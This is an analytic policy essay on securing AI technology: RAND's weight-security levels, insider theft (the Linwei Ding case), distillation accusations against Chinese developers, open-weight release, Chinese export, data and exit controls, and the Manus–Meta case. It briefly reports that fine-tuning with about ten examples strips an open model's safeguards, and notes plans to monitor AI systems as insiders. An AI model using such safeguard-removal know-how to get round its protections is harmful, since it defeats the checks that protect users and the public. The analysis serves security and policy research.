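Anthropic's staff did have scarce skills. The first letter barred the company's foreign employees from the models they had helped to build, and the ban lasted two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over a longer period, it would make American AI companies much less attractive to foreign researchers.

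The United States relies heavily on such people. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions, 37 per cent had earned their first degree in the United States and about 63 per cent had earned it abroad, including 38 per cent in China. The share who studied abroad is only a rough measure of how many are foreign-born, and it overstates how many the order would have restricted, because some had become citizens or permanent residents.

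Excluding researchers can also help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his US security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program. One case can't show how often this happens, but a researcher who leaves an American AI company today would take know-how to the next employer, as ASML's engineers did.

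Governments can limit this downside without giving up controls on staff. The Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, exempted permanent employees of companies from the allied group, and Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Neither exemption guards against insider theft. Vetting individual employees is better suited to that than excluding people by nationality, because it can also identify US citizens who intend to steal, although background checks take longer than issuing a letter.

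## Theft and copying of AI models

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one takes far fewer. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, just fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. A buyer who can't get the chips to train a model can still find one server, so chip controls do little to stop anyone from using a model they have stolen. They do make it harder for the thief to serve millions of users or develop the model further, which takes many more chips.

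*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while generating a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) cost less than half a cent. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but an engineer can memorise it, and an expert might infer it from the weights. Weights had already leaked in 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers and somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

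### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

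| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Machines | Buildings | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Ordinary cloud data centers | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system | Guards, visitor records | Regular training and drills |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult | Searches for intruders and hidden devices | Insider-threat program, joint approval of sensitive access |
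| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware | No personal devices near the machines | Integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for storage | Supervision of everyone who enters | Protection for executives and key staff |

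RAND meant the measures as a starting point for security teams, not a standard companies could certify against. SL2 leaves out insider threats, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the main cybersecurity condition in the Diffusion Rule, and adds many measures the rule did not require.

The study also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. These layers add little protection if one administrator can switch them all off. Extra spending on defence against one kind of attack also doesn't make up for neglecting another. Even if a laboratory guards its main server perfectly, an attacker can still steal the model from a copy on a researcher's laptop.

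The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) specifies what SL5 would require, drawing on US government rules for secret facilities.

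### What the laboratories claim

Outsiders can't reliably place any leading laboratory on this scale, because companies keep most of their security details secret. They have good reason to, since a full description would help attackers. Independent audits could check the details without publishing them, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

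Available estimates put the laboratories below SL4. A security researcher's talk, *Security*, places most of them between SL2 and SL3, and the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates are informed guesses. The article also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached its Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than the loss of its weights, but this breach happened on the day the company launched the model for selected partners.

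Anthropic's public claims fit these estimates. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company hopes that its models are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but promises no specific level of protection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main work systems under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It was still aiming to upgrade its security broadly by July 2027.

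Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it alone. Google DeepMind similarly wants the field as a whole to adopt SL4 for automated AI research, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also finds that DeepMind's levels follow RAND's goals but not its concrete measures. AI Lab Watch, a critical newsletter, reports that DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4 for different abilities, and finds no details that would make the plans credible.

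OpenAI has described security measures without saying which RAND security level they meet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, tighter network access and stronger encryption of weights.

The companies' reluctance to move first is understandable, because a developer that adopts SL4 alone slows its own research, and a thief can still steal a competitor's model. This is Varian's weakest-link problem, and a legal minimum for all developers would address it. DeepMind adds that for some abilities the higher levels may not justify the harm to innovation, because defenders can adapt after a theft. That argument is more persuasive for a model's ability to find software flaws, which their owners can repair, than for its ability to help make a pathogen.

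### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case involved designs rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

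Around June 2022 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he had founded and was running a second one. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors claim he didn't tell Google about either company, and that an intern used his badge at the office while he was in China. According to the 2024 indictment, Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, about nineteen months after he began uploading files.

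In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

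Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still went unnoticed for more than a year at Google, which has a large security staff. An employee working with a foreign intelligence service would probably have been more careful.

Access limits could have reduced what Ding took but not prevented all of the theft, because he needed some of this information for his job. A background check at hiring would not have found the Chinese business ties in the case, because they began three years later. Repeated checks on outside work and foreign travel would have been more likely to catch him, as would comparing badge records with his laptop's location. Rules based on immigration status would have missed him after he became a permanent resident in 2021, because he no longer counted as foreign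 under the deemed-export rule.

Chip controls also protected Google in this case, because anyone trying to copy its supercomputer from Ding's files would still have needed a foundry able to make the chips.

### A reliability program for an AI laboratory

Nuclear weapons sites have long run programs to screen and monitor staff with sensitive access. A similar program at an AI laboratory would start by listing the jobs that involve unreleased weights, the code that protects them, or the most valuable algorithms. People in those jobs would undergo background checks before getting access and periodically afterward, and would declare outside work, investments and foreign contacts. Two people would have to approve any unusual handling of weights, software would flag strange access patterns, and a manager could suspend someone's access while investigating a concern. When employees left, the laboratory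 would end their access at once and review what they had recently opened.

The program would need to cover senior people too. Anthropic recommends that AI companies restrict insiders, including the chief executive, once AI can automate research. It also intends to monitor AI systems as insiders, because they now do much of the work inside its network.

The number of people with access to the weights matters more than how well they are vetted. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the weights each year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. Vetting that halves each person's risk lowers this to 39 per cent, while cutting the number to 30 without any vetting lowers it to 3 per cent. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others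 thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software would ease the conflict, since most researchers need to use a model but not to read its weights.

Algorithms are harder to protect this way. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can give away some ideas in a brief conversation or a few lines of code. They recommend dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method. To protect against the most capable states, a laboratory might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would slow research, because researchers make progress partly by talking across teams.

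Employees can reasonably object to an employer that studies their debts, health and friendships, especially if the managers who do this also decide promotions. Someone who wants to report a safety problem may also keep quiet if every file they open leaves a record. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and a company can't consult intelligence files as a government can. False alarms would also be common. If one of 1,000 employees is a thief, and screening catches thieves 80 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest staff, it will flag about 50 innocent people and may still miss the thief.

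Nationality is the most sensitive part of vetting. The Chinese government can pressure employees whose families live in China, and employers should consider that risk case by case. But US law generally forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin, and a ban on Chinese citizens would exclude many of the field's best researchers to stop a few thieves. Strict vetting of any kind also hurts recruitment if competitors don't require it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the strictest measures might need government support and years of preparation.

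### Distillation

To distil a model, a company needs only the model's answers, which it can get as a customer. RAND lists distillation among 38 methods of attack and treats it as a separate route that other security measures may not block.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House of Representatives committee on China that DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to get around its access restrictions and had collected outputs for distillation, but it did not say how many. Eleven days later Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell to companies in China, and it said the three had gone through resellers who hid the traffic among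 ordinary requests.

The three companies did not respond to reporters' requests for comment at the time. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in September 2025, during the peer review of its R1 paper for *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data might contain some. Anthropic favours strict controls on China and has not published the account records behind its claims, so outsiders have to take its numbers partly on trust.

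The US government sided with the developers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. The remote-access rule that followed in November did not address distillation.

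How much a copier gains depends on which abilities it tries to copy. In a 2023 study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style and little of its knowledge. Later experiments in copying step-by-step reasoning were much more successful. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model, to train a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which then scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent. A Qwen model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored 47 per cent. A team led by Stanford researchers raised a similar model's score on that competition from 27 to 50 per cent with only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, though the test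 has just 30 questions.

These results probably overstate what a company can take from Claude or ChatGPT. DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning, while American developers usually show customers a summary or hide it. Competition mathematics is also a narrow skill with answers that are easy to check. And the student model needs a strong base model, which must first be trained on a lot of text with many chips. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier might still take stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

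Still, 150,000 exchanges could matter if DeepSeek chose them well, and copying on this scale is cheap. If the 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $480,000. They would take up about 130 gigabytes as text, far less than a large model's weights. If a limit on outgoing data meant that stealing a one-terabyte model took six months, that much text could still get out in a little over three weeks.

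Distillation therefore weakens chip controls most when a follower already has a good base model and wants to catch up on particular skills. Distillation is much less helpful for overtaking the leader. Chip controls and checks on users complement each other, because a developer short of chips gets less use out of the answers it collects. Anthropic made the same argument for keeping chip controls.

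### Open-weight release

Security measures also don't restrict access to a model once its developer publishes the weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have released the weights of major models, so an ability that one of them copies from a closed American model may soon be free for anyone to download. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that gap stays the same and a government's rival is satisfied with published models, securing the latest model's weights delays the rival by roughly three months.

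For misuse, the main problem is that a developer can't enforce safeguards on somebody else's computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on a closed model that customers could adapt through the developer's service, but in that case the developer can watch for the attack and cut off the customer's account.

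Gomes nevertheless opposes simple restrictions on open weights. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so downloading one is among their few ways to avoid depending on foreign cloud companies. If governments block that option and offer nothing else, Gomes expects users to turn to informal copies and providers that nobody supervises. *The Open-Weight Paradox* instead proposes letting weights circulate and building safeguards into the chips that run them, under an international body with functions like the IAEA's. Gomes's warning about unsupervised use is plausible, and an American ban wouldn't stop Chinese releases anyway. But existing chips lack the proposed safeguards and will stay in use for years, and small models already run on ordinary laptops.

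### The limits of US data controls

The United States restricts some exports of data, but for reasons that have little to do with training frontier models. The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in effect since April 2025, forbids or restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, even if names have been removed. For example, the rule covers genetic data on more than 100 people, fingerprints and other biometric data on more than 1,000, and health or financial records on more than 10,000.

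The rule forbids Americans from selling such data to buyers tied to those countries. It allows some employment, investment and supplier agreements if the American company meets security requirements. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot that could reproduce the health records in its training data. Selling access to that chatbot could count as selling the records.

Language models learn mostly from web pages, books and computer code. The rule excludes lawfully public data, so a Chinese developer can download the same web archives as an American one. The developer can also pay experts to write sample answers, or collect them from another model, without using anyone's medical history. The rule matters more for specialised models in medicine or biology, which may need thousands of patients' records or genomes, but the developer can look for those in other countries, including in China's large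 hospital systems.

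## China's controls on algorithms, data and staff

American controls mostly aim to keep chips from China. Chinese companies are short of those chips but have good engineers and methods of their own, so the Chinese government mostly tries to stop technology, data and people from leaving. Some of its controls are published rules, but others are known only from press reports citing unnamed sources, and outsiders can't tell exactly how those work.

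| Control | What triggers it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology catalogue | Transferring a listed technology abroad | Published rule |
| Data assessments | Sending abroad important data, or personal data on many people | Published rule |
| Advice not to visit the United States (2025) | Being a leading AI founder or researcher | Wall Street Journal report |
| Prior approval for foreign travel (2026) | Officials' view of a person's importance | Bloomberg report |
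| Order 837 (July 2026) | Investing abroad | Published rule |
| Exit bans under Order 841 (September 2026) | Breaking export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Published rule |

### Algorithms in the export catalogue

China's commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), lists 23 prohibited technologies and 109 restricted ones. Most have nothing to do with computing; the prohibited list includes methods for making traditional xuan paper.

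The catalogue became important for AI in August 2020, when the ministries added technology that learns users' preferences and recommends content to match, as TikTok's algorithm does. President Trump had just ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, its video app. From then on, ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm to an American buyer. When the two governments agreed on a plan for TikTok's American business in September 2025, Chinese officials said it would include a licence to use the algorithm.

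The other AI entries cover speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces and automatic marking of exam papers. Since December 2023 they have applied only to technology specialised for Chinese or for the languages of China's ethnic minorities. Covington reports that the 2023 revision cut the whole catalogue from 164 items to 134. The July 2025 revision added battery and lithium technology and did not change the AI entries.

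The software section therefore has no entry for general language models or for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It does restrict software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. A single H100 performs about twenty times that many on 8-bit numbers, although the catalogue doesn't specify a number format. Officials could perhaps stretch this entry to cover the software that lets thousands of chips train one model together, but there is no well-known case of this.

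According to Covington, Chinese law treats any transfer of technology out of mainland China through trade, investment or technical cooperation as an export, so a company can export technology without selling it. If the technology is restricted, the company must get a letter of intent from the provincial commerce authorities before it can sign a binding contract and apply for the export licence. The applicant must be registered in China, so a foreign buyer has to work through a Chinese subsidiary or an agent. For technology outside the catalogue, the company only has to register the contract.

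This order of steps lets officials stop a deal before anyone has committed to it. But the catalogue doesn't explain how officials decide on restricted technologies, so a company has little basis for predicting their decision.

### Data leaving the country

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has assessed the security of large data transfers abroad since September 2022. In March 2024 it relaxed the thresholds, which now depend on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

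| Data sent abroad | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Any "important" data | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on more than 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data on more than 10,000 people | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None |

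Sensitive data includes health records, biometrics and bank details. Important data is anything whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. A company has to treat data as important only if the authorities have told it to or published a notice. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules. Some data is exempt, including personal data that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sent back without adding any Chinese personal or important data.

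Like the American bulk data rule, these rules do little to limit training on public text. They matter more to a Chinese company that wants to train a model on its own users' conversations in a foreign data center. A company that rents chips abroad has to get its training data there. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data. If such data includes the conversations of more than a million Chinese users, the company needs an assessment before taking it abroad. China's data rules can therefore hinder Chinese companies that are trying to avoid American chip controls.

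### Approval to travel

An engineer can take know-how abroad without carrying any files. The Chinese government has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies, who often have to hand in their passports. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but had not forbidden them to go.

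*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. Officials were reportedly choosing people by their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. American controls on people, by contrast, have depended on citizenship and residence.

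No published regulation sets out this system. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Bloomberg's sources couldn't say how many people the measure would affect. The report is plausible because the measure extends an old practice to a new group. But readers can't judge the sources' motives, and there are no figures on how often officials refuse a trip.

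### Exit bans under Order 841

State Council Order 841 puts some exit bans into published law. Article 4, the important provision for AI companies, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) includes the article in full. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), describes travel warnings and application rules but doesn't mention technology.

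Lawyers Song and Guan (2026) stress that officials can use this provision against someone only if there has been a violation, not merely because of the person's occupation or employer. The travel approvals that Bloomberg described don't require a violation, since officials select people by their importance.

Even so, Article 4 gives officials wide discretion. They can ban someone for illegal border crossing only after that person has served a period of detention, but a ban for an export violation doesn't require any earlier penalty. Bans for border offences, and for crimes abroad that endanger national security, last between six months and three years. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that bans for export violations have no set length, and that the government has issued no detailed rules for applying them. Officials must give the person written reasons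 and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily cover a dispute over AI.

The government could already stop people at the border under the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported concern that the new order legalises measures long in a grey area. China's internet regulator replied that the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). The same article quotes the consultancy Trivium, which saw the rules as further evidence of how serious China is about keeping technical knowledge in the country.

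### Investment abroad and how the rules combine

State Council Order 837 covers investment abroad. It defines investment more broadly than earlier rules did, to include loans, guarantees, indirect holdings and investments by individuals (Reed Smith, 2026). It also sets up a separate national security review. Article 13 applies export and data rules to the services that go with an investment, including training, technical guidance and staff postings.

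A Shanghai company that wants to open an AI laboratory in Singapore has to check its code against the catalogue and its user data against the data thresholds. Order 837 covers both the money it sends and the engineers it posts to the laboratory to train new staff. Its best researcher may need approval to travel. If she breaks the export rules while abroad and later returns to China, officials can stop her from leaving again.

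Order 841 therefore adds to the consequences of breaking the other rules, but it doesn't cover what those rules leave out. If the catalogue doesn't list a technology, taking it abroad without a licence may not be a violation, and officials would need a violation of some other rule to justify a ban. The reported travel approvals don't have this weakness, and they can stop someone before any know-how leaves the country, whereas a ban under Order 841 comes after the violation.

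In *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), CMS expects that Orders 837 and 841 will make Chinese companies more cautious about exporting technology and that their foreign partners will therefore wait longer for deals.

### Manus, from Beijing to Meta

Only one prominent AI case, that of Manus, has tested most of these controls. Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. Its first versions were built by engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which Xiao Hong founded in 2022. Manus became popular soon after its launch in March 2025. The American venture capital firm Benchmark then invested, which prompted an inquiry by the US Treasury.

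That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, settled there. Mint's *Meta preparing to unwind $2.5 billion Manus acquisition*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says most of the company's employees in China moved too. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) mentions layoffs in China.

No Chinese control stopped Manus's move to Singapore. Transferring its technology there probably counted as an export, but it is less clear that the company needed a licence. TechNode treats core AI algorithms as restricted technology, and reports that the parties failed to make the required declarations on technology and data. The catalogue only partly supports treating the algorithms as restricted. It could apply to a Chinese-language interface or to software that learns users' preferences, but it has no entry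 for agents. The data rules may not have applied to much of Manus's data either, if most of its users were outside China.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion and said that no Chinese ownership would remain (Fortune, 2025). The sale closed before Chinese officials had reviewed it. In January the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment, according to HK01's *英媒：中國限制Manus聯合創辦人出境*.

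In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials questioned the two about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country. They could still travel within China. UDN's *Manus創辦人傳遭大陸限制出境 陸官方欲干預Meta併購* adds that they faced no formal investigation or charge at that point, and that the suspected violations would probably not have led to severe penalties. 鄭's *中國禁止Manus兩名高管出境？* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

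On 27 April the NDRC used its power to review foreign investment to prohibit the purchase and order the parties to cancel it. Mint reports that officials believed this power applied because Beijing Butterfly Effect was still a Chinese company. They reportedly gave Meta and Manus several weeks to undo the deal, including by removing any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems.

### Unwinding the sale

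Meta had already paid the investors and moved Manus's staff into its Singapore offices. From the beginning of June, Meta blocked the staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the sale. Manus resumed independent operations in September.

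Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Tencent and other investors bought the shares back from Meta. An unnamed source told the newspaper that both founders were free to leave China again. On 8 October Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors.

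| Step | Control that mattered | Where the know-how was |
|---|---|---|
| Development, 2022 to 2025 | None | China |
| Move to Singapore, summer 2025 | None, though export rules may have applied | Much of it left with the staff |
| Sale to Meta, December 2025 | None before the sale closed | Meta gained access |
| Review, January to April 2026 | Exit bans on the founders | Founders in China, much of the staff in Singapore |
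| Cancellation, April to September 2026 | Foreign investment review, probably helped by the exit bans | Meta had to remove technology and data |
| Independence, since September 2026 | Chinese ownership | Singapore and, increasingly, Beijing |

The investment review provided the legal order, but without other leverage the NDRC would have had trouble enforcing it against an American company and a Singaporean one. The founders were in China and couldn't leave. Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, and several of the former investors had large Chinese businesses to protect. The travel bans seem to have been part of the bargain. In August, UDN's *Manus將恢復獨立營運 創辦人旅行禁令傳擬解禁* cited a report that officials planned to lift them as Manus separated from Meta. These pressures all operated at once, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

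Order 841 took effect after Manus had resumed independent operations, so it played no part in the cancellation. But the case may have influenced the order, which gives officials a clearer legal basis for bans in similar disputes.

Much of the know-how had already left China by the time the NDRC acted. Manus's engineers had been in Singapore for most of a year, and Meta had owned the company for four months and begun building Manus's software into its own products. Meta could delete the code and data, but its engineers would still know how Manus worked. Ji had also described some of the methods in a public blog post in July 2025.

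The loss was probably modest because Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Its staff therefore knew more about making a good product than about training a frontier model. If DeepSeek's engineers had moved abroad, they would have taken knowledge that matters much more to China's position in AI.

China regained ownership of Manus and some of the company's future work. According to *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, a December 2026 commentary in Lianhe Zaobao, Manus was developing a product for the Chinese market and had been hiring developers in Beijing. But it still had more than 100 employees in Singapore, an important base for its foreign business.

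### Keeping people or losing them sooner

An analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by HK01, thought Beijing wanted to use the Manus case as leverage in trade talks with Washington. The analyst thought it also wanted to discourage researchers from developing a product in China, registering the company abroad and selling it to an American buyer. Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* concludes that moving a company to Singapore doesn't put its technology beyond Beijing's reach.

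The warning also hurts China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders and investors, who had used Singapore to raise foreign money and find partners. Selling shares on a foreign stock market may not be an alternative. Lianhe Zaobao cites reports that Chinese regulators may no longer approve foreign listings by companies that operate in China through a foreign parent.

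Founders may respond by leaving before they have built anything. Bloomberg's report raised the same possibility for engineers, who may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Travel approvals are poorly suited to preventing early departures, because officials can't easily tell which students will become important.

A hypothetical example shows how many more graduates would have to emigrate early to cancel out the effect of travel controls. Suppose that 20 per cent of 1,000 new AI graduates emigrate at once and 4 per cent of the rest leave each year. After ten years, about 530 remain in China. If travel controls reduce the yearly loss to 1 per cent, about 720 remain. But if the prospect of such controls makes 41 per cent of graduates emigrate at once, about 530 remain, the same as without controls.

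Whether the government would then have gained anything depends on whether it mainly wants to protect know-how or keep talent. Graduates know few secrets, so losing them early gives away less know-how than losing experienced engineers would. But China would also have fewer experienced engineers in the meantime, and more of its graduates would be working for foreign competitors. The controls may also deter Chinese researchers abroad from accepting a job in Hangzhou, because they might need permission to leave again.

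Another weakness of exit bans is that they work only on people inside China. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore, but China could stop them from leaving because they had gone to Beijing when officials summoned them. Founders summoned in the future may stay abroad and send a lawyer instead.

Nobody has published evidence on how these effects balance. The travel approvals are too recent and too secret for anyone to compare departures before and after. Even a fall in departures would be hard to attribute to the approvals, because Chinese companies have been raising pay and American immigration rules have become stricter.

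### Why Chinese companies still publish their models

Chinese law doesn't clearly stop companies from giving away finished models, even though the government restricts their engineers' holidays. The catalogue has no entry for general language models, and publishing one for free doesn't fit easily within the definition of exports, which is based on trade, investment and cooperation. Model weights aren't personal data either, except perhaps where a model can reproduce a person's records.

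Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their model weights. A foreign bank that distrusts Chinese cloud services can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. This suits developers that are short of chips, because their users supply the computing power. The government also supports open-source development in the State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor quoted by SMU, took the openness of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models as a sign that China was fairly relaxed about AI. He also thought Beijing did not want to stop AI companies from expanding abroad. The Manus decision made that second view much harder to believe.

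Keeping AI staff in the country while releasing models can be consistent, because a model's weights reveal little about failed experiments or how a team chose what to try next. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in 2024 that a closed model gives only a brief advantage and that his company's lasting strength was its team and their know-how. If he is right, a government that wants to preserve that strength should worry more about losing engineers than about model downloads. His argument has limits, since DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods.

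China loses little by publishing its models as long as American companies have better ones, because those companies gain few new abilities from them. That would change if a Chinese developer took the lead. Alibaba already keeps some of its largest models closed, presumably for commercial reasons. *Çin teknoloji bilgisini sınırda tutacak Çıkış yasağı dönemi başladı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, says that Beijing has discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models. It gives no source, and no published Chinese rule limits such access.

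## Proposed treaties limiting chips, training and research

The United States and China use their controls to keep technology from other countries, not to slow their own AI companies. Some researchers have designed treaties that would slow development everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's plan for four linked institutions, including an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

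Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a broader treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cover chips, training runs, research and researchers. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

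### Registering chips and capping training

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. Each member country would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Companies could still own and use their chips there, but inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing.

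Governments would have 120 days to gather these clusters and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would be affected. The threshold in the US remote-access rule is about 47 times higher than sixteen H100s.

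The limits on training depend on the number of computational operations.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
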